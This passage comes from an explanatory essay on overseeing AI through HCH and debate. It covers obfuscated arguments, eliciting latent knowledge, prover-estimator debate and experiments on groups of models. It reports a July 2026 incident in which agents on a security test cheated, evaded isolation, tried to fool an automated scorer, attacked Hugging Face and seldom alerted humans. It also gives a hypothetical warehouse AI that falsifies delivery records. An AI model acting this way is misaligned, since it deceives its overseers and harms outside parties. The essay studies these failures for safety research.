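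A second commenter suggested that the filter could reject any computation that HCH could not understand within kn steps, but did not think this was what Christiano had in mind. Such a filter might reject Ramanujan's theorems along with anything malicious, as might an overseer who refuses to reward what it doesn't understand.

### Knowledge lost between people

Even if all of a computation's knowledge can be put into words, the people in the tree have to pass it to one another in pieces without losing what matters. The critics who compare HCH with companies and governments blame much of the difficulty on a shortage of good ways to divide a problem. People can reuse existing divisions, such as the stages of a production line, but are bad at finding new ones.

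The base human's first step in the bridge example shows how a sensible division of a question can go wrong. He asks separately about cost, safety and the people who cross. Suppose the riverbed under the north pier is soft, which would double the cost of a new bridge and make the old one less safe. The copies working on cost and safety each assume that somebody else is looking at the ground. Both answer their questions carefully, but the top copy never learns about the riverbed.

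The critics point to intelligence agencies, which, like HCH, exist to inform a few people at the top. In the critics' experience, such organisations work no better than others. The critics also argue that delegation can't make up for certain kinds of ignorance. If the man at the top can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fraud, he probably can't tell who would be good at choosing experts either, so he faces the same difficulty each time he delegates the choice. He may also start with the wrong question. "Repair or replace?" is only an attempt to say what the council cares about, and if it is a poor attempt, the work below won't correct it unless somebody notices the mistake.

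Defenders of HCH reply that the base human could send the whole question, undivided, to a large community of copies, in which many teams try different approaches and criticise each other's results. The copies could also ask for context whenever a request seemed unclear. Some of the teams would probably think of the riverbed. If none of them could answer the question, a cautious group would tell the council so instead of giving it a bad plan.

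Critics still object that the copies have to know what to check for. A team that has overlooked something gets no signal of this, and asking more copies helps only if one of them can see what was missed. Defenders may be right in each case that the humans will work out what to do, but when they give this reply to every objection, they are relying on the humans to get a long list of things right, and nobody has written that list down.

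This dispute bears more on universality than on honesty. The critics have not shown that HCH would be malicious, because a tree that admits its ignorance is not trying to mislead anybody. But an overseer fails to dominate a computation if it says "we don't know" when the computation contains the relevant knowledge. An honest admission of ignorance is good enough for a council that wants advice on its bridge, but a filter that gives the same answer must either reject the computation or let it through unexamined.

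### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A more precise objection came from research on debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides who wins. A debate follows one path through a large tree of claims. At each step, the debaters choose a claim to examine, until they reach one simple enough for the judge to assess. Researchers hoped that an honest debater could always steer towards the flaw in a false argument, so that a short debate could test an argument too long for anyone to read. This hope matters for HCH because an HCH tree would work through roughly the full tree of claims.

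Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often defeat this plan by making an argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, although neither knows where. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose the bridge is unsafe, and a dishonest debater wants to argue that it is safe. She picks a statement that nobody present can check and that is about as likely to be true as false, such as "the north pier stands on rock". She then makes two claims:

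1. The north pier stands on rock.
2. If the north pier stands on rock, the bridge is safe.

Exactly one of these claims is false. The second is false if the pier stands on rock, because the bridge is unsafe. Otherwise the first is false, and the second counts as true because logicians treat an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. Her opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which claim to attack. Whichever he chooses, she can split it in the same way with another uncertain statement. After twenty rounds of splitting every claim, her argument consists of about a million claims, only one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. A judge who looks at one claim will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

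The opponent can say that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest opponent could say the same about a long and correct argument, and the two cases would look nearly the same to the judge. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics problems, and as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every problem they studied. In reply to a question, they said they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The results are therefore good evidence that the tactic worked on their own debaters, but weaker evidence about how common it would be elsewhere.

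With a large enough budget, the idealised HCH can assign a copy of the human to each of the million claims instead of choosing one path through them. One of the copies will find the false claim if it is simple enough for the human to judge. Obfuscation therefore does not show that HCH could never know what a computation knows, but it does threaten the hope that HCH could do so on a small budget. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an argument may be short in a form that an AI system can judge but far too long to write out in a form that people can judge. If the human version is a million times as long, a small k will not be enough.

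The practical schemes have a worse problem, because a trained model only approximates the tree. Barnes and Christiano say that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in iterated amplification is a division into subquestions that the model can't answer. People can't always tell a tree with this flaw from a sound one without unpacking the whole tree.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hope was "overly optimistic". If debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with that power. Earlier results suggested that people could trust far more, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. They also note that experts, of whom Ramanujan is an extreme example, are justified in being 90 per cent sure of many more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step.

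Some arguments are hard to obfuscate. If an argument fails only when many of its supporting claims are false, the judge can learn something useful by checking a few at random. An honest debater might also start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is the kind that could hide a flaw. This works well when the reason for suspicion is easy to explain. But an experienced physicist, for example, may only be able to say that an approach feels messy, which is of little use to a judge.

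### Asking the model itself

In the same work, Barnes and Christiano say that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough for debate to check. To supervise models that make such decisions, researchers would need to find a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, or work out when to trust what a model has learned from its data.

In 2021 Christiano turned to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a model to report what it knows, including things that people cannot check. In an interview with AXRP that year, he illustrated why this matters with an AI system that manages a warehouse. Its delivery records go to a data centre, where developers use them for further training. If the system cares only about those records, it has a motive to falsify them. Suppose it does so once, and the developers find out and add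 the incident to the training data as a mistake. The system could learn to focus on deliveries, but it could also learn to keep all evidence of falsification from reaching the data centre next time.

A system that learned the second lesson would know that the figures were false, and the aim is to get it to say so. But developers can reward honest answers only on questions where they know the truth, and Barnes and Christiano had already warned that such training is likely to favour answers that sound plausible to the supervisors. A model that reports the truth and one that reports what its supervisors would believe give the same answers whenever the supervisors are right. The two rules about Alice's happiness were impossible to tell apart for the same reason.

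The goal has hardly changed since Christiano defined universality. Eliciting latent knowledge is also meant to let people know whatever the model knows, but its method is quite different. A universal HCH would work out the model's knowledge by human reasoning, with every step in terms a person could follow, whereas eliciting latent knowledge tries to use the model's own understanding even when no such steps exist. The change suggests that Christiano had become less confident that HCH could be universal with a reasonable amount of computation. It is weaker evidence that he thought HCH could not be universal at all, because obfuscated arguments make a large tree need much more computation without making it impossible.

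### Prover-estimator debate

Other researchers went on trying to repair debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the second debater has to do. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw in her argument, only to say how likely each of her claims is to be true. The debate runs like this:

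1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She then offers several subclaims that bear on the claim.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new figure for the original claim.
4. If the new figure differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
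5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with Bob's probability for that subclaim. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new figure.

Suppose Alice offers five subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.8. If Alice picks one at random and says that 0.8 is too low, she will gain 0.2 four times in five and otherwise lose 0.8, so on average she gains nothing. Obfuscation no longer helps her, because it hides the flaw from her as well as from Bob, and she can gain on average only by knowing something that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

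An honest Alice can profit if Bob's figures are wrong. Bob may be able to keep up a false estimate for several rounds by adjusting later figures to match, but eventually he has to give an accurate one or face the human judge. Because the rewards grow from round to round, Alice gains more when Bob is caught than she lost in all the earlier rounds.

The main theorem turns this into two guarantees. Let d be the depth of the debate, and let ρ measure how sensitive Alice's argument is to errors. If each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρε of being wrong. Then, on all but a small share of questions:

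honest Alice's expected payoff ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

Against any strategy that Alice might use, there is a reply for Bob that limits her average payoff over all the questions:

Alice's average payoff ≤ (chance that her answer is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

Here η is a small margin that Bob can reduce by doing more work. Alice therefore earns the most by answering correctly. Bob's work grows moderately with the length of the problem, but it includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to divide her argument into only a few pieces at each step.

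The first guarantee assumes that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in her own argument and that the argument is stable, which in practice means that ρ is small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. A sixth of all the studies could turn out to be worthless before the majority changed, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

Stability also decides how many debates training needs before the rewards become informative. The number grows roughly as ρᵈ. For a debate ten levels deep with five subclaims at each step, all of them true, the difference is enormous:

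| How the subclaims support the conclusion | ρ | Debates needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| All five must be true | 5 | 9.8 million |
| Any three of the five are enough | 5/3 | 165 |

In the first row, the method does no better than checking random paths through the tree. Most mathematical proofs belong in this row, because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. Obfuscated arguments belong there too, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. It rejects both, which is safer than accepting both. The second guarantee does not depend on stability, so an obfuscated argument should fail even if nobody recognises it as one. But Barnes and Christiano wanted to accept long, fragile arguments that are correct, and that part of the problem remains unsolved.

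An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 version corrects this. The corrected theorem still shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs this strategy requires the true answers, which would take an impractical amount of computation to find, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces a similar strategy.

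The guarantees also hold only on average over a range of questions. An attacker who can choose the question may find one on which Bob does badly, and the average would barely change. The theorem assumes that human judgement in the last round is correct. If a wording misleads every copy of the base human, it will mislead the judge too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they would like future methods to address.

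The first assumption brings back the Ramanujan objection. A model that knows a result by intuition may be unable to break it into subclaims it can answer, and would then lose the debate despite being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give mathematical subclaims as formal proofs for a computer to check, and use debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. That would cover Ramanujan's theorems once someone had proved them, but many were first proved years after his death.

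## What experiments with people and AI models show

Nobody can run HCH, but researchers have tested parts of it. They have asked people to judge arguments one step at a time, divided a very long task among calls to a language model, and let many copies of a model interact. In July 2026, a group of AI agents began working together on something nobody had asked them to do, and left a long record of how it happened.

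### People who saw one step of an argument

A person who sees only a small part of an argument may be too poorly informed to notice that it is misleading. Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied how to divide thinking among people with little context, tested this with film reviews. William Saunders, who had calculated how little a low-bandwidth overseer could read, was one of the researchers. The experiment worked like this:

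1. An expert read a whole review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false.
2. The expert built a case for the claim, even if it was false, out of subclaims and quotations from the review.
3. A second expert chose short quotations that counted against each step.
4. Judges saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and said how likely its conclusion was.
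5. The researchers combined the judgments on each step and accepted the claim only if every step passed.

They analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. When they saw the steps of a two-level argument, the result depended heavily on how the researchers combined their judgments:

| Rule for accepting a claim | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
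|---|---|---|
| On every step, even the most sceptical judge gives a probability of roughly 23% or more | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |
| On every step, about three-quarters of the judges give more than 50% | 12 of 24 | 9 of 25 |

Under the strict rule, the judges caught nearly every misleading argument. But the researchers picked that rule after seeing the data, because it kept false acceptances low. The looser rule gave the right verdict on 28 of the 49 claims, little better than chance.

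The strict rule also rejects sound arguments more often in larger trees. The two-level arguments had about four steps each, so if steps fail independently, each step in a sound argument passed about 81 per cent of the time. At that rate, a sound argument with twenty steps would pass less than 2 per cent of the time. This estimate is rough, because some true claims failed for other reasons, such as being ambiguous.

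Judges tended to believe what they read. On most steps their average estimate was above 50 per cent, even when the claim was false. In eight of the nine false acceptances under the looser rule, they didn't notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that he was glad about the political message. He was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

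The second expert could not point this out, because he could reply only with quotations and no quotation described the gap. HCH's filter would have an advantage here, since its critics can write objections in their own words. Ought proposed letting experts do the same but had not yet tried it.

Some information was hard to fit into one step. A reviewer can praise a film over two paragraphs without stating in any one sentence that it is good. In another case, a reviewer called some activists "kids" and "brats", and these quotations seemed to show that they were in high school. The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review. Wei Dai's translator has the same difficulty, because she needs the whole sentence to use her French.

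The experiment was easier than HCH in one way, because the argument was divided up by experts who had read everything, while in HCH someone who doesn't yet know the answer has to do this. The judges also disagreed widely, so under the strict rule a single sceptic could get a bad step rejected. Copies of one person lack this advantage, because if the base human overlooks a gap, his copies will probably overlook it too.

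### A million steps without a mistake

Language models can be used to test much larger divisions of labour. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With twenty discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves.

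For each move, the system made separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were signs of faulty reasoning. Short answers were wrong about one time in a thousand, while answers longer than about 700 tokens (pieces of words) were wrong about one time in ten. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error.

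The mathematics explains why a small lead is enough. Let p be the chance that one answer is right, k the lead needed to win the vote, and s the number of steps. If errors are independent and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the chance of a perfect run is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With p at 0.999, the formula gives these results for the puzzle and for a tree of ten levels with ten subquestions per person:

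| Lead needed, k | Perfect run of 1,048,575 moves | No errors in a tree of 1,111,111,111 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost never | almost never |
| 2 | 35% | almost never |
| 3 | 99.9% | 33% |
| 4 | more than 99.99% | 99.9% |

The tree is about a thousand times larger than the puzzle but needs a lead only one vote bigger. If the errors in a tree really were random, its size would not be a major obstacle. This is encouraging for Christiano's idea of making a group more reliable than its members.

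However, the puzzle suits voting unusually well. Once the strategy is fixed, every position has one correct move, so the system can count votes by looking for identical answers. That would not work for an open question like the council's. The models were also given the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between carrying out a plan and having the insight to make one, and they tested only how well the models carried out a plan. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, they let models divide the task themselves and vote on the divisions. They call the results promising, but multiplying numbers is very different from advising a council.

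As with the filter, voting also makes errors more likely on any step where one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Most steps in the puzzle were far from this point, but a few had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed eighteen rounds of voting. In a test that accepted long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than expected by chance. These are mild, harmless examples of Shah's harder threat model, in which particular inputs cause failure.

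Meyerson and colleagues suggest that dividing work this finely could make AI safer, because each call has a narrow task that people can audit, and independent calls have little opportunity to collude. That would help against a single call that tried to do harm. But their system resembles the chess program that copies carry out by hand. The calls carried out more than a million small steps of a plan that none of them had devised, and voting removed any departure from it. If the plan had been harmful and the calls had not detected this, voting would have kept them following it just as closely.

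### Habits that appear only in groups

The calls in the puzzle had no contact except to pass on a position. When models respond repeatedly to one another, a group can develop preferences that a test of one model would miss. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with a naming game. They put copies of one model into groups of 24 and repeatedly paired two at random. Each copy chose a letter from a list, gaining 100 points if the two letters matched and losing 50 if they did not. It could see its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a group. With each of the four models they tried, the whole group came to use the same letter.

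Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual copies had shown no preference. In one test, copies of the model Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M. In 10,000 trials with no history, they chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with no preference. By their third round, they chose M about 56 per cent of the time. More experienced copies favoured M, so newer ones encountered it more often, and M's advantage grew.

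The cause was that the copies reacted differently to mirror-image histories. A copy that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time. When the letters were swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. The individuals therefore did have a bias, but it appeared only after certain experiences, so a test with an empty memory could not reveal it. Someone who vetted the base human by asking him questions one at a time could miss a bias in the same way.

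Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the rival letter to groups that had already agreed. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. In a group of 48, 2 per cent is a single agent. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people that found a threshold of about 25 per cent. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started out agreeing on the weaker letter abandoned it without any outside pressure. A turned copy's influence in HCH might therefore depend heavily on whether his message suits the habits of the people who read it.

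Later work suggests that tests on small groups of language models may not predict what larger groups do. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction can strengthen a model's bias, create a new one or override a preference it already had, and that these effects do not change steadily with group size. Above a critical size, though, a mathematical model could predict the outcome.

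Conformity can change which opinion a group of AI agents settles on. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), evenly divided groups consistently moved to one side of a question about gender, but conformity could also pull a group away from the side it would naturally have chosen. In another case, however, groups returned to their usual view even when nearly everyone started on the opposite side. *Physics of Agents* (2026), which simulated around 10,000 communities, includes a group of eight that started mostly on one side of a question and ended on the other after eight rounds of messages.

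All the copies in HCH are the same person, but a practical version might combine different models. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that when models of different strengths play the naming game together, the stronger model's choice takes over. The paper's explanation is that larger models more firmly repeat whatever is most common in their memory. If this also happens outside the game, a tree that mixed an older, trusted model with a newer one might gradually adopt the newer one's habits, which would be a problem if the older model was there to check the newer one.

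These studies show that selection among messages can produce results nobody intended, as the theory of memetic selection predicts, but they do not show selection producing a goal. When a group settles on the letter M, no part of the group works to keep M in use, and the choice of letter affects nothing outside the game. The naming game also rewards agreement and feeds each choice back into the group, while in basic HCH a copy answers once and never learns what the others said.

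### Agents that organised themselves

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI developed a common purpose outside a designed experiment. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of computer security skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many agents had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way, and some of those agents began looking for ways to cheat. One found a place where other agents could read what it wrote, and asked for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them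 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The attack was several steps removed from the agents' original goal of passing the test. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject a solution obtained by cheating, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. Some thought Hugging Face might hold clues. Many who joined the attack had no clear idea how it would help and hoped to find something useful. An organisation can drift from its original goal in this way through delegation, as the assistants did when they counted every YouTube view three times.

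A few agents did much of the organising. One inherited notes from an agent with the same task and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. The agents also developed rules about who owned a piece of work and who could veto a plan. They often seem to have followed these rules sensibly, but coordination sometimes failed and led to conflict.

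Some of these practices spread much as memetic selection would suggest. The first agent to create a personal mailbox never received a message in it. About five hours later, another agent seems to have had the same idea independently, because the main board had become crowded. Other agents used this second mailbox, and at least one copied the idea after seeing how it worked. Mailboxes solved a problem many agents had, so they spread because they were useful as well as catchy.

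After one agent showed that there was a way into Hugging Face, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. Each agent that joined gave the next one more reason to join. Similarly, the colleagues who pass on a warning about the dam seem to endorse it because they have all repeated it.

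The agents sometimes restrained one another. One agent proposed emailing a real person to ask for access to some data and asked the others for consent. Another vetoed this as manipulation, and the first agent dropped the idea. At least one agent refused to join the attack. But Wijk and colleagues found only a few cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead.

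Unlike the groups that agreed on a letter, these agents pursued an outcome. When one approach failed they tried another, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. Together they did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done. But the attack was brief, and activity fell sharply when many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running at the same time.

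The case is still a poor match for malicious computation in HCH. The agents were trained systems trying to get a good score, whereas HCH consists of imitations of a person trying to answer a question. The agents could also use tools, work for days and read messages from anyone on the board. They were already disposed to beat the test before they met one another. About 95 per cent were copies of a single research model, so any tendency to cheat in one was probably present in nearly all of them. In HCH, this would be more like starting with a human who has bad values than like a bad goal emerging among good people.

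The agents' readiness to help one another is harder to explain. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Almost all wanted information about the scorer, and 21 also mentioned helping their peers or the group. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may partly explain their readiness to help, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

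### Models that checked the record

The investigation was also an informal trial of something like the filter. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, far too little time to read the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave the transcripts to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large nested trees of further agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could by hand.

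The investigators say they could not have done an inquiry like this in the time without this help. But the checkers made mistakes that went unnoticed for a while, and their reports often did not highlight the most important findings. GPT-5.6 Sol also often "uncritically adopt[ed] the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. This is close to what the filter most needs to avoid, because its checkers are supposed to treat a transcript as untrusted input.

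A further difficulty was that about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were themselves running GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any checker lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught one that did. The same question about whether checkers are honest arises whenever HCH uses copies of the base human to check his own work.

This was a much weaker check than Christiano's design. The investigators do not describe searching for the strongest possible criticism and then having independent judges vote on it. Nobody had a list of the problems in the transcripts, so the investigators could not measure how many the checkers missed. Better instructions improved the results somewhat, but the investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. A tree of models can therefore be very useful for finding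 out what happened in a huge record even if it is far from finding everything the record contains.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of these tests measures whether a group of well-meaning people can acquire a stable goal that no member holds. Ought's judges assessed arguments that experts had already written. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the plan for the puzzle, agreement was the only outcome to pursue in the naming game, and OpenAI's agents were already trying to beat a test.

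In a direct test, people who want to help, or models that closely imitate such people, would answer questions through several levels of delegation for many rounds, with nobody planting a false message or a hidden aim. Researchers could look for answers that repeatedly pushed whoever asked towards the same outcome. They could then change the circumstances so that those answers no longer had that effect, and see whether the group found a new way to reach that outcome.

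A positive result would give Shah the concrete example he asked for. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because even if a thousand trees showed no sign of a goal, the same formula used for testing a trained model would give about a 50 per cent chance of at least one failure in the next thousand. The test would provide even less evidence about trees much larger than those the researchers could run.
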